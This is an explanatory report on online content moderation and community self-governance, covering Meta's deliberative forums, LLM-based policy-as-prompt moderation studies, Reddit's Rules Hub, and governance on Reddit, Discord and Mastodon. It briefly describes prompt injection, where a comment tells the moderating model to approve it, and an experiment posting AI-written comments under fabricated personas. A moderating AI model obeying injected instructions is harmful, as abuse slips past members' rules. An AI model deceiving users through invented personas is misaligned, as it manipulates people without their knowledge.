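The Stanford lab describes the recommendations as "not punitive" because most of the harsher penalties fell short of a majority. But participants generally moved toward stricter moderation. Support rose for every penalty in the table, and a small majority came to favor stopping creators from earning money, though most participants did not support bans.

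The individual shifts behind the 12-point increase were probably small, since average support for access to video rose only from 6.8 to 7.3 on the questionnaire's scale from 0 to 10. A control group of similar size answered the same questionnaires without deliberating, so researchers can separate the forum's effect from changes that would have happened anyway. But the announcement of the results gives only the deliberators' figures, so its percentages don't show the effect of deliberation alone.

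A sample this large will include small minorities, but most participants may never meet them. About 63 of 6,300 people would belong to a minority that makes up 1 percent of users. If the organizers sorted everyone at random into groups of ten, about nine in ten groups would discuss harassment without any member of that minority.

### What Meta did next

In Meta's announcement of the forum, *Improving People's Experiences Through Community Forums*, Harris (2022) called the forum's recommendations "non-binding" and promised that the company would explain any actions it took. When the forum ended, 79 percent of participants were confident that Meta would take the results seriously.

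Meta credits the forum with "a direct role" in one change. It added mute assist, a form of automatic speech detection, to the tools it offers creators on Horizon, its virtual-reality platform. Mute assist works in public worlds, but the forum's central question was about members-only ones. On its page about the forum, updated in March 2026, Meta calls the forum a pilot that established "proof of concept" and doesn't respond to the proposals one by one. This falls well short of Ovadya's duty to respond, which would have required Meta to explain, for instance, why it did or didn't require creators to take a course that 78 percent of participants supported.

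Meta's later forums have been about AI products. In October 2023, 1,545 people in Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States discussed how chatbots should deal with users. Broxmeyer (2024), in *Leading the Way in Governance Innovation With Community Forums on AI*, reported that opinions on some questions shifted by as much as 20.5 percent and that the findings could "help plan for future work." A year later, 887 people in five other countries discussed AI agents. In November 2025, 503 people in India and the United States took part in an industry-wide forum on agents. The Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *AI Wearables* describes forums in the same two countries with 550 participants. Among Meta's forums, only the two held in 2022 dealt with what users may post or how they may treat one another.

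### Whoever asks the question

Random selection makes it hard for active users to take over an assembly, but it doesn't limit the influence of the organization that convenes it. Meta chose the subject of the harassment forum and decided what to do with the results. The process did have some outside checks. An advisory committee vetted the briefing materials, and more than 80 percent of participants thought the experts had presented different views in a balanced way. But participants are less likely to notice an option that nobody mentioned than an imbalance in the arguments they heard.

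The European Commission's 2023 citizens' panel on virtual worlds illustrates the danger that organizers will steer participants. Over three weekends, 150 people produced 23 recommendations. Petit and Oleart attended all three sessions for *Citizenwashing EU Tech Policy* (2026). The Commission had asked what should guide the development of "desirable and fair virtual worlds," which left no room to ask whether public bodies should support them at all. Organizers played a promotional video by the carmaker Renault without offering a critical view. In the final working session, one participant was still asking for a definition of the metaverse.

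More than a quarter of the recommendations concerned research, innovation, development and the labor market, and only one mentioned binding legislation. Petit and Oleart call the exercise "citizenwashing," meaning that it gave existing policy the appearance of public support. Their conclusion rests partly on interpretation, and participants might have favored investment anyway. A second panel with a broader question and more critical experts would have been a good test of this.

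### Should the answer bind the company?

*Democratic AI is Possible* (Ovadya, Redman and colleagues, 2024) offers a scale for how much power an organization has given up. At level 0 it decides alone, and at level 1 it takes advice. At level 2 it must carry out a decision unless it uses a veto procedure fixed beforehand, and at level 3 it has no veto. Level 4 adds conditions that trigger a binding process automatically, and at level 5 democratic bodies also control when and how these processes happen. The paper places Meta's forums on AI at level 1. Formally, Facebook's old votes came close to level 4, because users' comments could trigger them, but the turnout rule kept them at level 1 in practice.

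In *Big Tech, Algorithmic Power, and Democratic Control*, the political theorist Ugur Aytac argues that boards of randomly selected citizens should have binding power over the algorithms that rank and recommend posts. A few companies now control which speech the public sees. Handing that control to governments would let politicians shape the debate that is supposed to hold them to account, and breaking up the companies would split the audience that makes a shared public debate possible. Randomly selected citizens don't have to seek reelection, and lobbyists can't influence a lottery the way they can influence an election. The same reasoning applies to rules about which posts to remove.

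A company that is free to ignore advice can adopt the recommendations it already liked and cite the assembly as support. Participants in the climate pilot wanted Meta to use similar processes for other decisions, but only if it acted on their recommendations.

Some arguments for involving the public don't require giving it binding powers. In LPE Project's *Dismantle or Democratize Big Tech*, the legal scholar Paul Gowder argues for giving the public direct authority over platforms' rules, partly because American companies often lack a good way to learn about the places they govern. That is a strong reason to consult people in those places, but a company could learn from their advice without having to follow it.

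The philosopher Cristina Lafont objects to giving randomly selected groups the power to make policy, because everyone else would have to defer to people they did not choose and can't vote out. She writes, in a line Petit and Oleart quote, "Empowering the few is hardly ever a way of empowering the many." The objection is serious when an assembly would replace an elected parliament, but weaker when it would replace a company's executives, whom users can't vote out either. It still matters for minorities. If most of a worldwide sample voted to tolerate coded insults against a religion, its followers would have to accept the decision of strangers and would have no election in which to reverse it.

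Böker argues in *Justification, Critique and Deliberative Legitimacy* that legitimacy requires citizens to demand justifications from those in power, and that small invited groups tend to serve the authorities that convene them. This objection also applies to advisory assemblies. An assembly would meet it better if outsiders could publicly challenge its agenda and conclusions.

Ovadya and colleagues favor more democratic control but warn against making decisions binding too early. If participants are poorly informed or unrepresentative, or if someone has manipulated the process, the company would be bound by a bad decision. That makes level 2 a reasonable next step for content rules. A platform could carry out an assembly's recommendations by default and refuse only on grounds it had listed beforehand, such as illegality or serious harm to a minority. It would have to publish its reasons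 for refusing and meet a deadline.

A company could still avoid unwelcome answers by never putting the question to an assembly. Ovadya's 2021 proposal suggests that a body like Meta's Oversight Board, the expert panel that reviews the company's decisions on individual posts, could choose the topics. A platform could also let users force a question onto the agenda, as 7,000 comments once did at Facebook. An organized campaign could easily collect that many comments, so the platform might require support from several countries. But the campaign could only get the question considered, because a lottery would choose the people who decide it, and about 100 of them would have to take part instead of 300 million.

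## What changes when a language model applies a community's rules?

Once a forum or an assembly has agreed on a rule, someone has to apply it to every new post. Volunteers can't read them all, and until recently the software that helped them searched for forbidden words or compared new posts with old ones. A language model can take the written rule itself as an instruction, so when members edit the rule, they also change how posts are moderated, though not always in the way they intended.

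### From labels to instructions

A classifier learns a rule only indirectly, from the labels of annotators who followed written guidelines. Palla, Redondo García and colleagues (2025) note in *Policy-as-Prompt* that when the guidelines change, relabeling the old posts is often impractical. The classifier may then keep enforcing parts of the old rule.

In policy-as-prompt, a developer puts the written rule into a language model's instructions, adds a post, and asks whether the post breaks the rule. This method doesn't use training labels, but the instructions can include examples, such as the cases the musicians discussed.

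One advantage of training on labels is that thousands of other labels outweigh one annotator's misreading of a guideline, whereas an ambiguous phrase in a prompt can affect every decision. Palla and colleagues also cite research in which models' performance changed when researchers replaced paragraphs with bullet points or altered capitalization, neither of which would change what a rule means to a person. To find out what its prompt does, a forum therefore has to try it on real posts and compare the results with people's verdicts. It still needs labels for this testing, but far fewer than it would need for training.

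### Crossmod and NormVio

Researchers fitted software to community norms well before language models could follow written rules. *Crossmod* (2019) presents a moderation system for Reddit, built by some of the researchers who had studied the site's hidden norms. They interviewed 11 moderators, then combined classifiers trained on past decisions from many communities. Four moderators reviewed comments that Crossmod had scored. The system correctly predicted whether they would remove a comment 86 percent of the time, and identified more than 87.5 percent of the comments they would remove.

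The moderators said they would have removed 95.3 percent of the comments that Crossmod flagged, yet 98.3 percent of those comments were still online. The moderators may not have seen them, or they may be stricter when a researcher asks for a verdict than in their daily work. A system's measured accuracy therefore depends on whether researchers compare its decisions with the answers moderators give in a study or with the removals they actually make.

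In *Detecting Community Sensitive Norm Violations in Online Conversations*, Park, Mendelsohn and colleagues (2021) also collected the reasons for removals. They found about 20,000 removed comments for which a moderator had publicly cited a rule, and matched them with about 32,000 conversations that moderators had left alone. Their dataset, NormVio, covers 3,200 subreddits and nine types of violation, from incivility to bad formatting. In r/Windows10, "Linux rules :)" counted as trolling. That comment contains nothing a toxicity classifier is built to detect, and Perspective, one such classifier, missed 42 percent of all the violations in the test data.

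The best model trained on NormVio had an average F1 of 78.64 out of 100. Putting the subreddit's name in front of the comment helped a great deal. In the harassment test, a model given only the comment found 39 of 205 violations and raised 171 false alarms. With the subreddit's name, it found 144 and raised 43 false alarms.

Much of the model's improvement on harassment came from learning which rule moderators would cite. The forum r/classicwow had eight rules, none of them about harassment, so its moderators removed harassing comments for incivility. A model given the forum's name could learn to label such comments as incivility. That helps a moderator give the right reason for a removal, but it doesn't mean the model catches more comments that deserve removal.

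Park and colleagues also trained a version that took the text of a rule along with the comment and predicted whether the comment broke the rule. This resembles policy-as-prompt, but the model first had to be trained on tens of thousands of examples. The figures for Crossmod and NormVio are now out of date because the language models available then were much weaker.

Training on past removals can still be useful. *SLM-Mod* (2024) reported that small models trained this way outperformed large general-purpose ones, and that some communities got better results from a model trained on other communities' data than from one trained on their own. *MoMoE* (Goyal, Zhan and colleagues, 2025) combined seven models that each specialize in one community with five that each specialize in one kind of violation. The community specialists reached the highest accuracy, but the violation specialists were more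 consistent across communities. A new forum has no past removals to train on, so it could start with violation specialists.

### Six models and 24 subreddits

*The Gray Area* (Alipour, Phadke and colleagues, 2026) tested how well six language models could apply the rules of 24 subreddits, most of them political or controversial, such as r/conspiracy and r/socialism. Each model was given a subreddit's name, description and rules, and had to approve or remove one comment. The researchers compared the answers with moderators' decisions in public logs from before December 2022.

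In about one case in seven, two moderators had taken opposite actions on the same comment, and the researchers counted the last action as correct. The table gives macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for approvals and removals. On an even mix of the two, tossing a coin would score about 0.5.

| Model | Undisputed, people only | Disputed between people | Disputed, with a bot involved |
|---|---|---|---|
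| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.61 | 0.51 | 0.59 |
| Gemini Flash | 0.60 | 0.46 | 0.60 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.60 | 0.39 | 0.56 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.60 | 0.46 | 0.57 |
| GPT-5 Mini | 0.59 | 0.42 | 0.56 |
| Qwen3 32B | 0.58 | 0.52 | 0.56 |

The models did poorly even where moderators had not disagreed. On those cases, the smaller Llama model scored almost the same as one nearly nine times its size, which suggests that all six lacked the same information, and none of them saw the thread. In addition, about 40 percent of the actions in the logs applied to whole threads. If the test included comments from those threads, nothing in the comments' text would explain why moderators had removed or restored them.

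Models score low on disputed cases partly because the researchers treated the last moderator's decision as the correct answer. A model that agrees with the first moderator is marked wrong, even if half the team would have agreed too. Moderators who reversed a colleague's decision did tend to be more experienced, having served 51 days longer on average than that colleague.

Alipour and colleagues conclude that better models may not solve the problem, because the text of a disputed comment contains too few clues. That seems right for a model that sees only the comment, since even a perfect reader would have to guess what "you people" meant. But policy-as-prompt makes it easy to include the thread. Adding the conversation gave mixed results on NormVio, though that experiment used a far less capable model. The six models in the 2026 test are also weaker than the best ones now available, so the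 test doesn't show how well a strong model would do with the whole conversation.

In the same test, the researchers tried eleven wordings of the prompt on the open models. Scores varied more across wordings for the smaller Qwen model (standard deviation 0.073) than for the larger one (0.032). A forum that uses a small model to save money may therefore have to spend more time on phrasing.

### Norms missing from the rulebook

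A written rule helps only if moderators follow it and it covers what they do. *Decoding the Rule Book* (Kim, Beniwal and colleagues, 2025) compared several systems on comments from 97 subreddits, using the 2016–17 collection of removals used in the study of Reddit's hidden norms. An unspecified version of ChatGPT had an average F1 of 0.56 with no information about the subreddit, 0.70 with its name, and 0.68 when the official rules were added. A classifier trained on each subreddit's own removals reached 0.81. Because the sample had equal numbers of removed and other comments, a program that removed everything would have scored about 0.67.

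The comparison probably understates the value of written rules. One prompt asked whether moderators would delete the comment, while the other asked whether the rules prohibited it. The researchers also left out r/The_Donald because it no longer existed, so they probably collected the rules years after the comments. The rules still helped in some forums, raising ChatGPT's score from 0.32 to 0.48 in r/fantasyfootball and from 0.57 to 0.70 in r/Games, though the trained classifier did much better in both.

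Kim and colleagues scored individual phrases by how strongly they predicted removal, to see what the trained classifiers had learned. In r/fantasyfootball, "should I use" predicted removal, probably because the forum bans separate threads about a member's own team. In r/Games, place names such as Utah had unusually high scores, and moderators often removed criticism of game companies. A reader would be unlikely to guess these patterns from the rule "No off-topic posts" alone.

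Some of these habits are hard to defend. When the researchers had chatbots write 50 comments that mentioned moderators without criticizing them, 16 of 60 trained classifiers flagged all 50. In 34 percent of subreddits, moderators had removed more than 80 percent of the comments in the dataset that contained the word "mod." Half of the comments in the dataset had been removed, but moderators remove only about 5 percent of all Reddit comments. Adjusting for that difference lowers the 80 percent to about 17 percent, which is still more than three times the usual rate.

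A classifier trained on those removals would continue the habit without anyone having to defend it. A model working from written rules would do so only if the moderators were willing to publish a rule against mentioning them. Some of the prompted model's disagreement with moderators may therefore be an improvement. But following only the written rules is a problem when an unwritten norm protects people, such as one that lets members of a group use a word about themselves that outsiders may not. The moderators would have to write that norm down, and a model that misreads the group's dialect could still misapply it.

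### Members who design a bot together

Ordinary members can also help write the model's instructions. *Botender* (Kuo, Seering and colleagues, 2025) presents a tool for doing this on Discord, drawing on the case-based approach of PolicyCraft. A member proposes a task for the community's bot in plain English, with a trigger (when the bot should act) and an action (what it should do). The tool then generates messages that members might post and shows how the bot would reply.

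The software chooses test messages likely to expose a weakness in the bot's instructions. One language model looks for vague phrases, such as "inappropriate language," a second for wording that fits only one situation, and a third for possible harm to the community, such as discouraging newcomers. Other models write test messages around these weaknesses, check that the bot's replies expose them, and select five. Members vote on whether each reply is good or bad. When someone edits the task, the software repeats all the saved tests so members can see if a fix for one case breaks another. By default, three members must approve a task before it goes live.

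In an online experiment, 90 people compared Botender's test cases with ordinary ones. Most thought Botender's revealed more ways to improve the instructions. The difference was smaller when they rated cases one at a time, with averages of 4.1 for Botender's and 3.5 for the ordinary ones.

Six Discord communities then used Botender for five days. The 31 participants made 137 proposals and deployed 69 tasks. They saved 800 test cases, and the software had written 95 percent of them. Participants said that 59 percent of their edits responded to a specific case and 37 percent to a general concern. One group hesitated to approve a "gaslighting" bot after seeing that its replies dismissed people's feelings. On a scale from 1 to 7, participants' average agreement that the bot reflected their community's needs, norms and culture was 6.1, and 30 of the 31 wanted to keep using it.

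The study's conditions were favorable, since each participant received $100, had to create or edit a proposal every day, and was already an active member or administrator. On the largest server, six people designed a bot for 429 members, and the researchers didn't ask the others what they thought of it. Few of the tasks involved moderation, and the bot could only reply to messages, not remove them. On one server, for example, it answered angry messages in the voice of an old cowboy calming his horse. It also saw one message at a time, with only the channel's name for context, so it would have missed the meaning of "you people," which depends on the conversation. The study shows that small groups can write and test a bot's instructions together. Kuo and colleagues did not test the harder question of whether members would accept such a bot's decision to delete their posts.

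### Reddit's Rules Hub

Reddit is now bringing policy-as-prompt to its volunteer moderators. Its Rules Hub uses language models to enforce a subreddit's rules based on a post's meaning, while the older tool, Automod, matches keywords, according to The Next Web's *Reddit’s new Rules Hub uses AI to enforce moderation by intent* (2026). In Reddit's description, quoted in Hutchinson's *Reddit expands test of moderation tools* (2026), moderators choose which rules the software enforces and whether it sends a suspect post to their queue, filters it or removes it. They can preview the results before turning on a rule and check logs afterward.

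By August 2026, Reddit had tested the tool with about 700 communities. Android Authority (2026) reported that the tool was open to newly created subreddits and that Reddit planned a wider release later in the year. It also reported that Reddit did not consider the tool ready to replace existing systems in larger or more complicated communities. Reddit expects Rules Hub and two related tools to eventually take over Automod's enforcement work.

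Each subreddit's moderators still control its rules and decide which ones to automate. Other members have a say only if the moderators give them one, as in the subreddits that hold polls. Reddit supplies the model, so moderators control the wording of the rules but not how the model applies them.

Whether a model queues comments for review or removes them matters because most comments break no rule, so many of those it flags may be harmless. Suppose a model catches 80 percent of violations and wrongly flags 20 percent of everything else, which is better than the prompted models' average results in the two studies. If 50 of a forum's 1,000 daily comments break a rule, the model will flag 40 of them and 190 harmless ones. Moderators who use the queue will read 230 comments instead of 1,000 and miss ten violations. If the model removes comments on its own, it will take down 190 harmless ones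 every day.

### What moderators learn by disagreeing

A model that makes very few mistakes might still harm a community. In *It is not enough to give your moderation rules to ChatGPT*, Neumann, Turk and colleagues (2026) argue that moderating means governing a community as well as applying its rules. Moderators discuss unclear cases, hear appeals, and adjust their rules as the community changes. If a model makes the decisions, moderators lose the practice that taught them what the rules mean, and the community loses people who can tell when a rule has stopped working.

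The rules may also change. Moderators might reword them until the model applies them correctly, leaving text that suits the software more than the members. Some might hide the full prompt to make the rules harder to evade, so the rules members see would differ from those the model applies.

Neumann and colleagues add that the model's developer and the platform may also give it instructions, which take priority over the forum's prompt. A football forum's prompt could allow members to insult one another, and the model might still remove the insults. A commenter can also include in a comment an instruction for the model to approve it, which is called prompt injection. The researchers conclude that models should only help people make decisions, partly because a model can't take responsibility for a decision that someone contests.

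The argument about lost expertise is a prediction, and its strength depends on what the model replaces. Bots already performed 44 percent of the actions in the logs that Alipour and colleagues studied, and some worked badly. One removed a comment containing the word "entrenched" because a filter for a banned topic matched the letters "tren." Communities don't learn much from decisions like that, and moderators don't learn much from one another when they decide cases alone.

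Keyword filters leave most judgment calls to people, but a language model can make those too. Its mistakes may also be harder to notice than a filter's mistaken match on "tren," because the model can give a plausible reason for them. If a model had made the decision about the edit that divided Wikipedia's editors, they might never have discovered that they meant different things by "damage."

### Easy cases, hard cases and trial runs

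Supporters of automation reply that it could give moderators more time for such disagreements. Meta's Oversight Board took public comments on language models in moderation in 2026. *Respecting Human Rights When Using LLMs in Content Moderation*, submitted in October by CyberWell, a nonprofit that works against online antisemitism, suggests that models could handle large volumes of posts, explain decisions to users better, and leave complex cases to people.

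Leaving complex cases to human moderators works only if the model can recognize them. CyberWell warns about coded language, such as a juice box emoji used to mean Jews because "juice" sounds like "Jews". A model that doesn't know the code will treat the post as an easy case and approve it. Once a moderator spots the code, policy-as-prompt has an advantage, because the moderator can add a sentence to the prompt that covers it the same day. If that sentence is carelessly worded, the model could also remove harmless posts that use the emoji, such as posts about packed lunches.

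A forum could keep its moderators in practice by having two of them judge a random sample of the cases the model has decided, without seeing its answers. A sample of 20 cases a day would produce about three to five disagreements to discuss, at the rates found in the studies that Koshy and colleagues cite. Those discussions would also help the team notice when a written rule no longer matches what the forum's members want. This would preserve much of what Neumann and colleagues want to protect, if the moderators have time for it and users can still appeal to a person.

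Models also let a community test a rule before adopting it. The musicians could run "Announce your own work only in the weekly thread" on last month's posts and read the ones it would have removed. Members could then consider the rule's effects as well as its wording when they vote. They should also run the old rule in two wordings that mean the same thing. If rewording alone changes the outcome for four posts in a hundred and the new rule changes it for six, most of the apparent effect may come from the model's sensitivity to phrasing.

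A trial on old posts can't show how people will write once the rule is in force. Some of the musicians will move their announcements to the weekly thread, while others will learn to have a friend ask a question and then post the announcement as the answer.

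## Who holds power when a community moderates itself?

The musicians can vote on a rule for their server, but its administrator can ignore the result, and the software gives the other members no way to replace the administrator. Many online communities have the same arrangement. So when a forum removes the comment "You people ruin every thread you touch," the decision may follow the members' norms or only the preferences of whoever can delete comments.

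### Popular rules, unpopular removals

In *Measuring User-Moderator Alignment on r/ChangeMyView*, Koshy, Bajpai and colleagues (2023) compared members' opinions with moderators' decisions on a large subreddit where people post a view they are willing to change and others argue against it. The researchers approached the moderators of 20 subreddits, and only this team agreed to open its private records. The team also publishes detailed guidelines and explains most removals, so members probably know more about how their subreddit is moderated than most Reddit users do.

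Each of the survey's 798 participants saw up to five reported comments and said whether they would remove each one and what they thought the moderators had done. They then rated the forum's five rules on a scale from 1 to 5 and went through the comments again with the rules in front of them.

Members liked the rules, which got average ratings between 3.5 and 4.5. But their opinions on 1,876 comments correlated only weakly to modestly with the moderators' decisions, from 0.15 to 0.45 depending on the rule. The weakest correlation was for one of the most popular rules, which requires direct replies to challenge some part of the original post. Moderators removed 80 percent of the comments reported for breaking it. Members guessed 39 percent, and would have removed slightly fewer than that themselves.

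The members didn't agree with one another either, so this doesn't necessarily mean the team was imposing its own taste. Two members judged each comment. For 244 comments reported under the rule about challenging the post, both wanted removal in 32 cases, one did in 114 and neither did in 98. Those are almost exactly the numbers to expect if each member had a 36.5 percent chance of choosing removal, whatever the comment was. Moderators can hardly follow the members' view of which comments to remove if the members don't share one. On the other four rules, pairs of members agreed a little more often than chance. By a rough calculation, if randomly chosen members had made those decisions, the correlation with general opinion would have been only about 0.4 to 0.5.

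The difference in strictness is harder to explain away. Moderators may be stricter because they see all the comments, more than 5,000 a day, while members mostly see the threads they read. A single reply agreeing with the original post may do no harm, but hundreds a day would ruin a debating forum. Members also said that a rule applied to a comment far more often than they had earlier said they would remove it, so some of the strictness they disliked came from rules they supported.

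The moderators knowingly went against the members on the least popular rule, which forbids accusing people of arguing in bad faith. A moderator told the researchers that the team adopted it "precisely because so many users disagreed" that such accusations were rude. It may still be a good rule for a debating forum, but it did not come from the members' existing norms.

The moderators disagreed among themselves. When four of them judged old comments again for the study, they differed from the team's actual decision 26 percent of the time, nearly as often as members did (30 percent). Koshy and colleagues also cite a larger study in which Reddit's moderators cared more about diversity and less about democracy than other users did.

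Koshy and colleagues suggest that a forum with popular rules and unpopular removals needs juries more than new rules. A jury might change this forum a great deal. If twelve members voted as the survey participants did, a majority would favor removal for only about one in ten comments reported under the rule about challenging the post. Jurors who read the rule first would probably remove more.

### Founders and their servers

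The media scholar Nathan Schneider started an email list of more than 500 people, so the software put him in control by default. When someone behaved badly, there was no policy to turn to, according to New Public's *The internet was supposed to be democratic. Why isn't it?* His essay, University of Colorado Boulder's *Implicit feudalism* (2021), contrasts such groups with his mother's garden club, which has formal written rules for making decisions and settling conflicts. Schneider writes that most neighborhood garden clubs have similar rules but most online communities don't.

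Schneider uses the term "implicit feudalism" for the way both software and custom push online communities toward nearly all-powerful administrators. He argues in *Admins, Mods, and Benevolent Dictators for Life* that the main check on these administrators is competition between their communities, and that platform companies hold the same kind of absolute power over all of them. He suspects that people who spend years in such communities learn to distrust their own ability to govern. He develops the argument at book length in *Governable Spaces* (2024).

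The description of the defaults is accurate for much of the internet. The claim about habits is more speculative, and some evidence counts against it. Members of six Discord communities readily took part when researchers gave them a tool for designing a bot together, although the researchers also paid them. Wikipedia is a large exception to the pattern, because its editors can take away an administrator's powers.

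Competition restrains a founder only if members can leave without losing much. Unsubscribing from a subreddit takes a second, but a musician who leaves her city's only busy server loses her audience. Departures can also make a bad rule look popular. If 300 of a forum's 1,000 members object to a rule and half of them leave, support among those who remain rises from 70 to 82 percent without anyone changing their mind. The survey of r/ChangeMyView reached only people who still commented there, so it may have missed the strongest objectors.

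No company oversees Mastodon's servers, and many people hope for better governance of online speech there. *Social media 'back in the hands of the people'?* (2026) questions the assumption that this makes its moderation legitimate. One reason for doubt is that a server's founders govern it alone. They have access to its data and decide who may join, as Kiene and colleagues describe. Users generally can't influence a server's policies directly, according to *Decentralised content moderation*.

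Users give a kind of consent to a founder's rules, because they chose their server and can move to another. This is better consent than most people have on Facebook, but it covers only the rules users saw when they joined, which the founder can change the next day. Choosing a server also doesn't give users a vote in how it is run, even if most are content with the founder they chose.

### When members agree on something harmful

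A community can be fully democratic and still do harm. Members of a forum might vote to flood a stranger's posts with insults. Or they might vote that "you people" is acceptable when it means Muslims, so that the forum's few Muslim members must put up with it or leave. Closer agreement between members and moderators would make both cases worse, because the moderators would carry out the majority's wishes more faithfully.

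Members of a minority harmed by a forum can at least argue, vote and leave, though they may lose a great deal by leaving. Outsiders it harms have no vote and can't escape by leaving, because they were never there. A community's right to govern itself is therefore a very weak defense when it hurts outsiders.

Other communities can protect themselves to some extent. When the server gab.social joined the Fediverse, hate speech spread rapidly from it to other servers, according to *Collaborative Content Moderation in the Fediverse* (2025). No central body could ban it, but each server's administrator could block it. Blocking keeps hostile posts away from the blocking server's members, but it doesn't stop people on the blocked server from organizing against someone, and it cuts off those who did nothing wrong.

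Administrators often share lists of servers to block, and whoever writes a popular list gains influence over servers they don't run. *Fediverse Blocklists* identifies three problems with these lists: they don't include the reasons for blocking each server, a server is either on the list or off it, and they can keep growing. Moderators interviewed for *Understanding Community-Level Blocklists in Decentralized Social Media* worried about blocking servers by mistake. The study suggests letting moderators vote on lists together.

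### Reddit against its moderators

The alternative is multi-level governance, in which a platform sets minimum rules for everyone and each community makes its own decisions beyond them. Reddit's own rules mostly concern extreme or illegal conduct, such as publishing someone's private details or inciting violence, while subreddits' rules keep discussion in line with each forum's purpose.

In *Decentralizing Platform Power*, Jhaver, Frey and Zhang (2021) compare 13 arrangements in which communities sit between a platform and its users, from Facebook Groups to Minecraft servers. They ask five questions about this middle level.

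- Do its responsibilities overlap with the platform's?
- Can one user belong to several communities?
- How free is a community from control by the platform or by its own members?
- Whom can it sanction?
- What help does it get from above and below?

Reddit and Mastodon both consist of many communities with their own rules, but Reddit can ban a subreddit or intervene in how it is run, while Mastodon's developers mainly supply code and have no such power over a server. Neither arrangement makes the people who run a community accountable to its members by default.

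A minimum rule also needs someone to enforce it. Jhaver and colleagues found little sign that platforms check how well communities moderate, except in the most public or outrageous cases. A small forum that quietly tolerates abuse of Muslims could break the platform's rules for years.

Reddit and its moderators came into open conflict in 2023, after the company decided to charge for access to its API, which outside apps use to exchange data with the site. The decision disrupted apps that many users preferred. Moderators protested by restricting access to their subreddits, and Reddit took over some of the protesting communities.

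On a property owner's view, Reddit should have prevailed because it runs the site, it had lent the moderators their authority, and the closures shut out people who had spent years writing in those forums and had no quarrel with the company.

In *Platform Federalism*, the law professor Monteiro (2026) sides with communities, proposing that users and the platform bargain collectively over a "compact" that lists the platform's powers and leaves the rest to communities. If the platform seized a subreddit during a protest, it would break the compact, and the community could go to a dispute body or a court. The platform could still act against a community that ignored the shared minimum standards. It might first remove posts and issue warnings, then supervise the community temporarily, and ban it only as a last resort. It could also replace the administrators without punishing other members, much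 as some federal countries let the national government step in when a state fails in its duties. To persuade companies to agree, Monteiro would make some of their legal protection from liability for users' posts depend on having a compact. No platform has tried the plan. *Platform Democracy Now!* (Gowder 2023) proposes a related structure, with several layers of councils that would make rules and judge disputes.

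Schneider's argument about founders suggests a third answer, that the members should have decided. The moderators who closed the subreddits were no more answerable to members than Reddit was, so neither side had a good claim to speak for the community. Letting members decide seems best for a protest, because closing a forum hurts them most. Moderators could close a forum for a few days while its members voted, and the company would have to accept the result. A compact that protects "communities" without specifying who speaks for them would mostly protect moderators.

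When a forum harasses outsiders, though, the platform should prevail even against a unanimous vote of its members, because the people with the most at stake have no vote. Monteiro accepts that communities may harm people who don't use social media at all, and leaves their protection to legislation as well.

### How to take over a vote

A small organized group can also capture a members' vote. Suppose a forum has 10,000 members, 200 of them vote on whether to keep its ban on slurs, and the ban survives by 120 votes to 80. If another 50 members who opposed the ban had organized and voted together, they would have defeated it by 130 to 120. Random selection makes this much harder, since a jury of twelve drawn from all 10,000 members would rarely include even one of the 50.

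But a lottery draws accounts, and one person may have many. Researchers from the University of Zurich used several accounts to post AI-written comments on r/ChangeMyView and test how persuasive the comments were. The accounts' personas included a rape victim and a Black man opposed to Black Lives Matter. The moderators learned of the experiment only when the researchers were preparing to publish, according to Community Signal's *University of Zurich researchers conducted an AI persuasion experiment*. Accounts that pass as members could also enter a jury pool. If each of the 50 organizers ran 100 accounts, they would hold about a third of the places in the pool, and a jury of twelve would include four of their accounts on average.

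A forum's moderators can rarely tell that two accounts belong to the same person, whereas a platform has technical data that may reveal it. Monteiro therefore leaves coordinated fake accounts to the platform. In *Securing Federated Platforms*, Roth and Lai found considerable obstacles to robust governance on networks such as Mastodon, and Monteiro notes that they recommend centralizing some moderation tasks, including the handling of coordinated fake accounts. Supporters of decentralized networks dispute that advice and have reason to be wary, but a community also can't govern itself if it can't tell its members from impostors.

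A group can capture a community's moderation without conspiring, because some members take part more than others. In the survey of r/ChangeMyView, each comment gave the person who wrote it a 20 percent chance of an invitation, so someone who commented ten times had an 89 percent chance. Even so, the people who completed the survey were less active than those invited, with a median of four comments on the forum in the past month compared with nine. Organizers who rely on volunteers therefore can't assume they know whether their sample leans toward more active or less active members.

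Active members supported all five rules more than similar but less active members did, and people with more removed comments supported them less. A jury of regulars would therefore tend to defend the existing rules. Barring anyone with a recently removed comment, to keep out troublemakers, would make the jury favor those rules even more.

The evidence for safeguards is uneven. Weibo assigned jurors at random for years, and Meta has used representative samples to discuss platform policy, so platforms can clearly carry out random selection. It is unclear whether random selection can protect a small forum from fake accounts. Researchers have studied quotas mainly through surveys and simulations, and in Chen and Lee's simulations a team that matched the population still protected Black and LGB people less than others.

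Most platforms allow appeals, but an appeal to the moderators who made the decision is a weak check on them. Reddit users can report abusive moderators to the company, which helps only if the company investigates. Rotating moderators has the least evidence behind it. Fixed terms would stop a moderator from holding power indefinitely. New moderators might also take more care, although the reasons Weibo's jurors wrote grew shorter even among newcomers.

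### Who benefits from unpaid work?

All these arrangements take people's time. Koshy and colleagues cite an estimate that volunteer moderation on Reddit is worth about $3.4 million a year. At $20 an hour, that is 170,000 hours a year, or about 466 a day. Juries of twelve spending five minutes on each of 10,000 disputed posts a day would need more than 20 times as much. The Reddit estimate could easily be low, because the hours moderators spend arguing over a rule or calming an angry member are hard to count.

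Counting hours also leaves out how unpleasant the work can be. Moderators have called their role thankless, and members who dislike a rule sometimes abuse them for enforcing it. The survey of r/ChangeMyView came with a warning that participants might see hate speech or references to suicide, and they could skip the comments. A moderator working through a queue can skip them only if a colleague takes over. Juries would spread this burden across more people but also increase the total, since twelve people would read a post that one moderator now reads.

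Volunteers can't easily adjust when a community grows suddenly. After Elon Musk took over Twitter in October 2022, an estimated two million of its users opened Mastodon accounts. In *Labour pains*, Spencer-Smith and Tomaz (2025) examine how administrators and moderators coped and find that the influx created different problems from those of large commercial platforms. A company can hire reviewers when its user numbers jump, but a volunteer administrator has to find more volunteers or close registration. Larger servers also tend to have longer rules, so their moderators have more to enforce.

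One view is that volunteer moderation is self-government, like tending a shared garden, where people don't expect wages and would resent a paid manager telling them what to plant. Volunteers who help decide what a forum is for have a say that contractors reviewing posts for Facebook don't. On a server that no company owns, no shareholders profit from the work, although *Fediverse Blocklists* still treats moderation there as labor.

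The opposing view is that volunteers do a job the company would otherwise have to pay for. *Decentralised content moderation* suggests that platforms sometimes hand moderation to users to cut costs and pass on difficult decisions. Reddit earns money from forums that would be unusable without moderators. Its response to the 2023 protest also weakens the claim that these forums govern themselves, since the company took control when some moderators used their authority against it.

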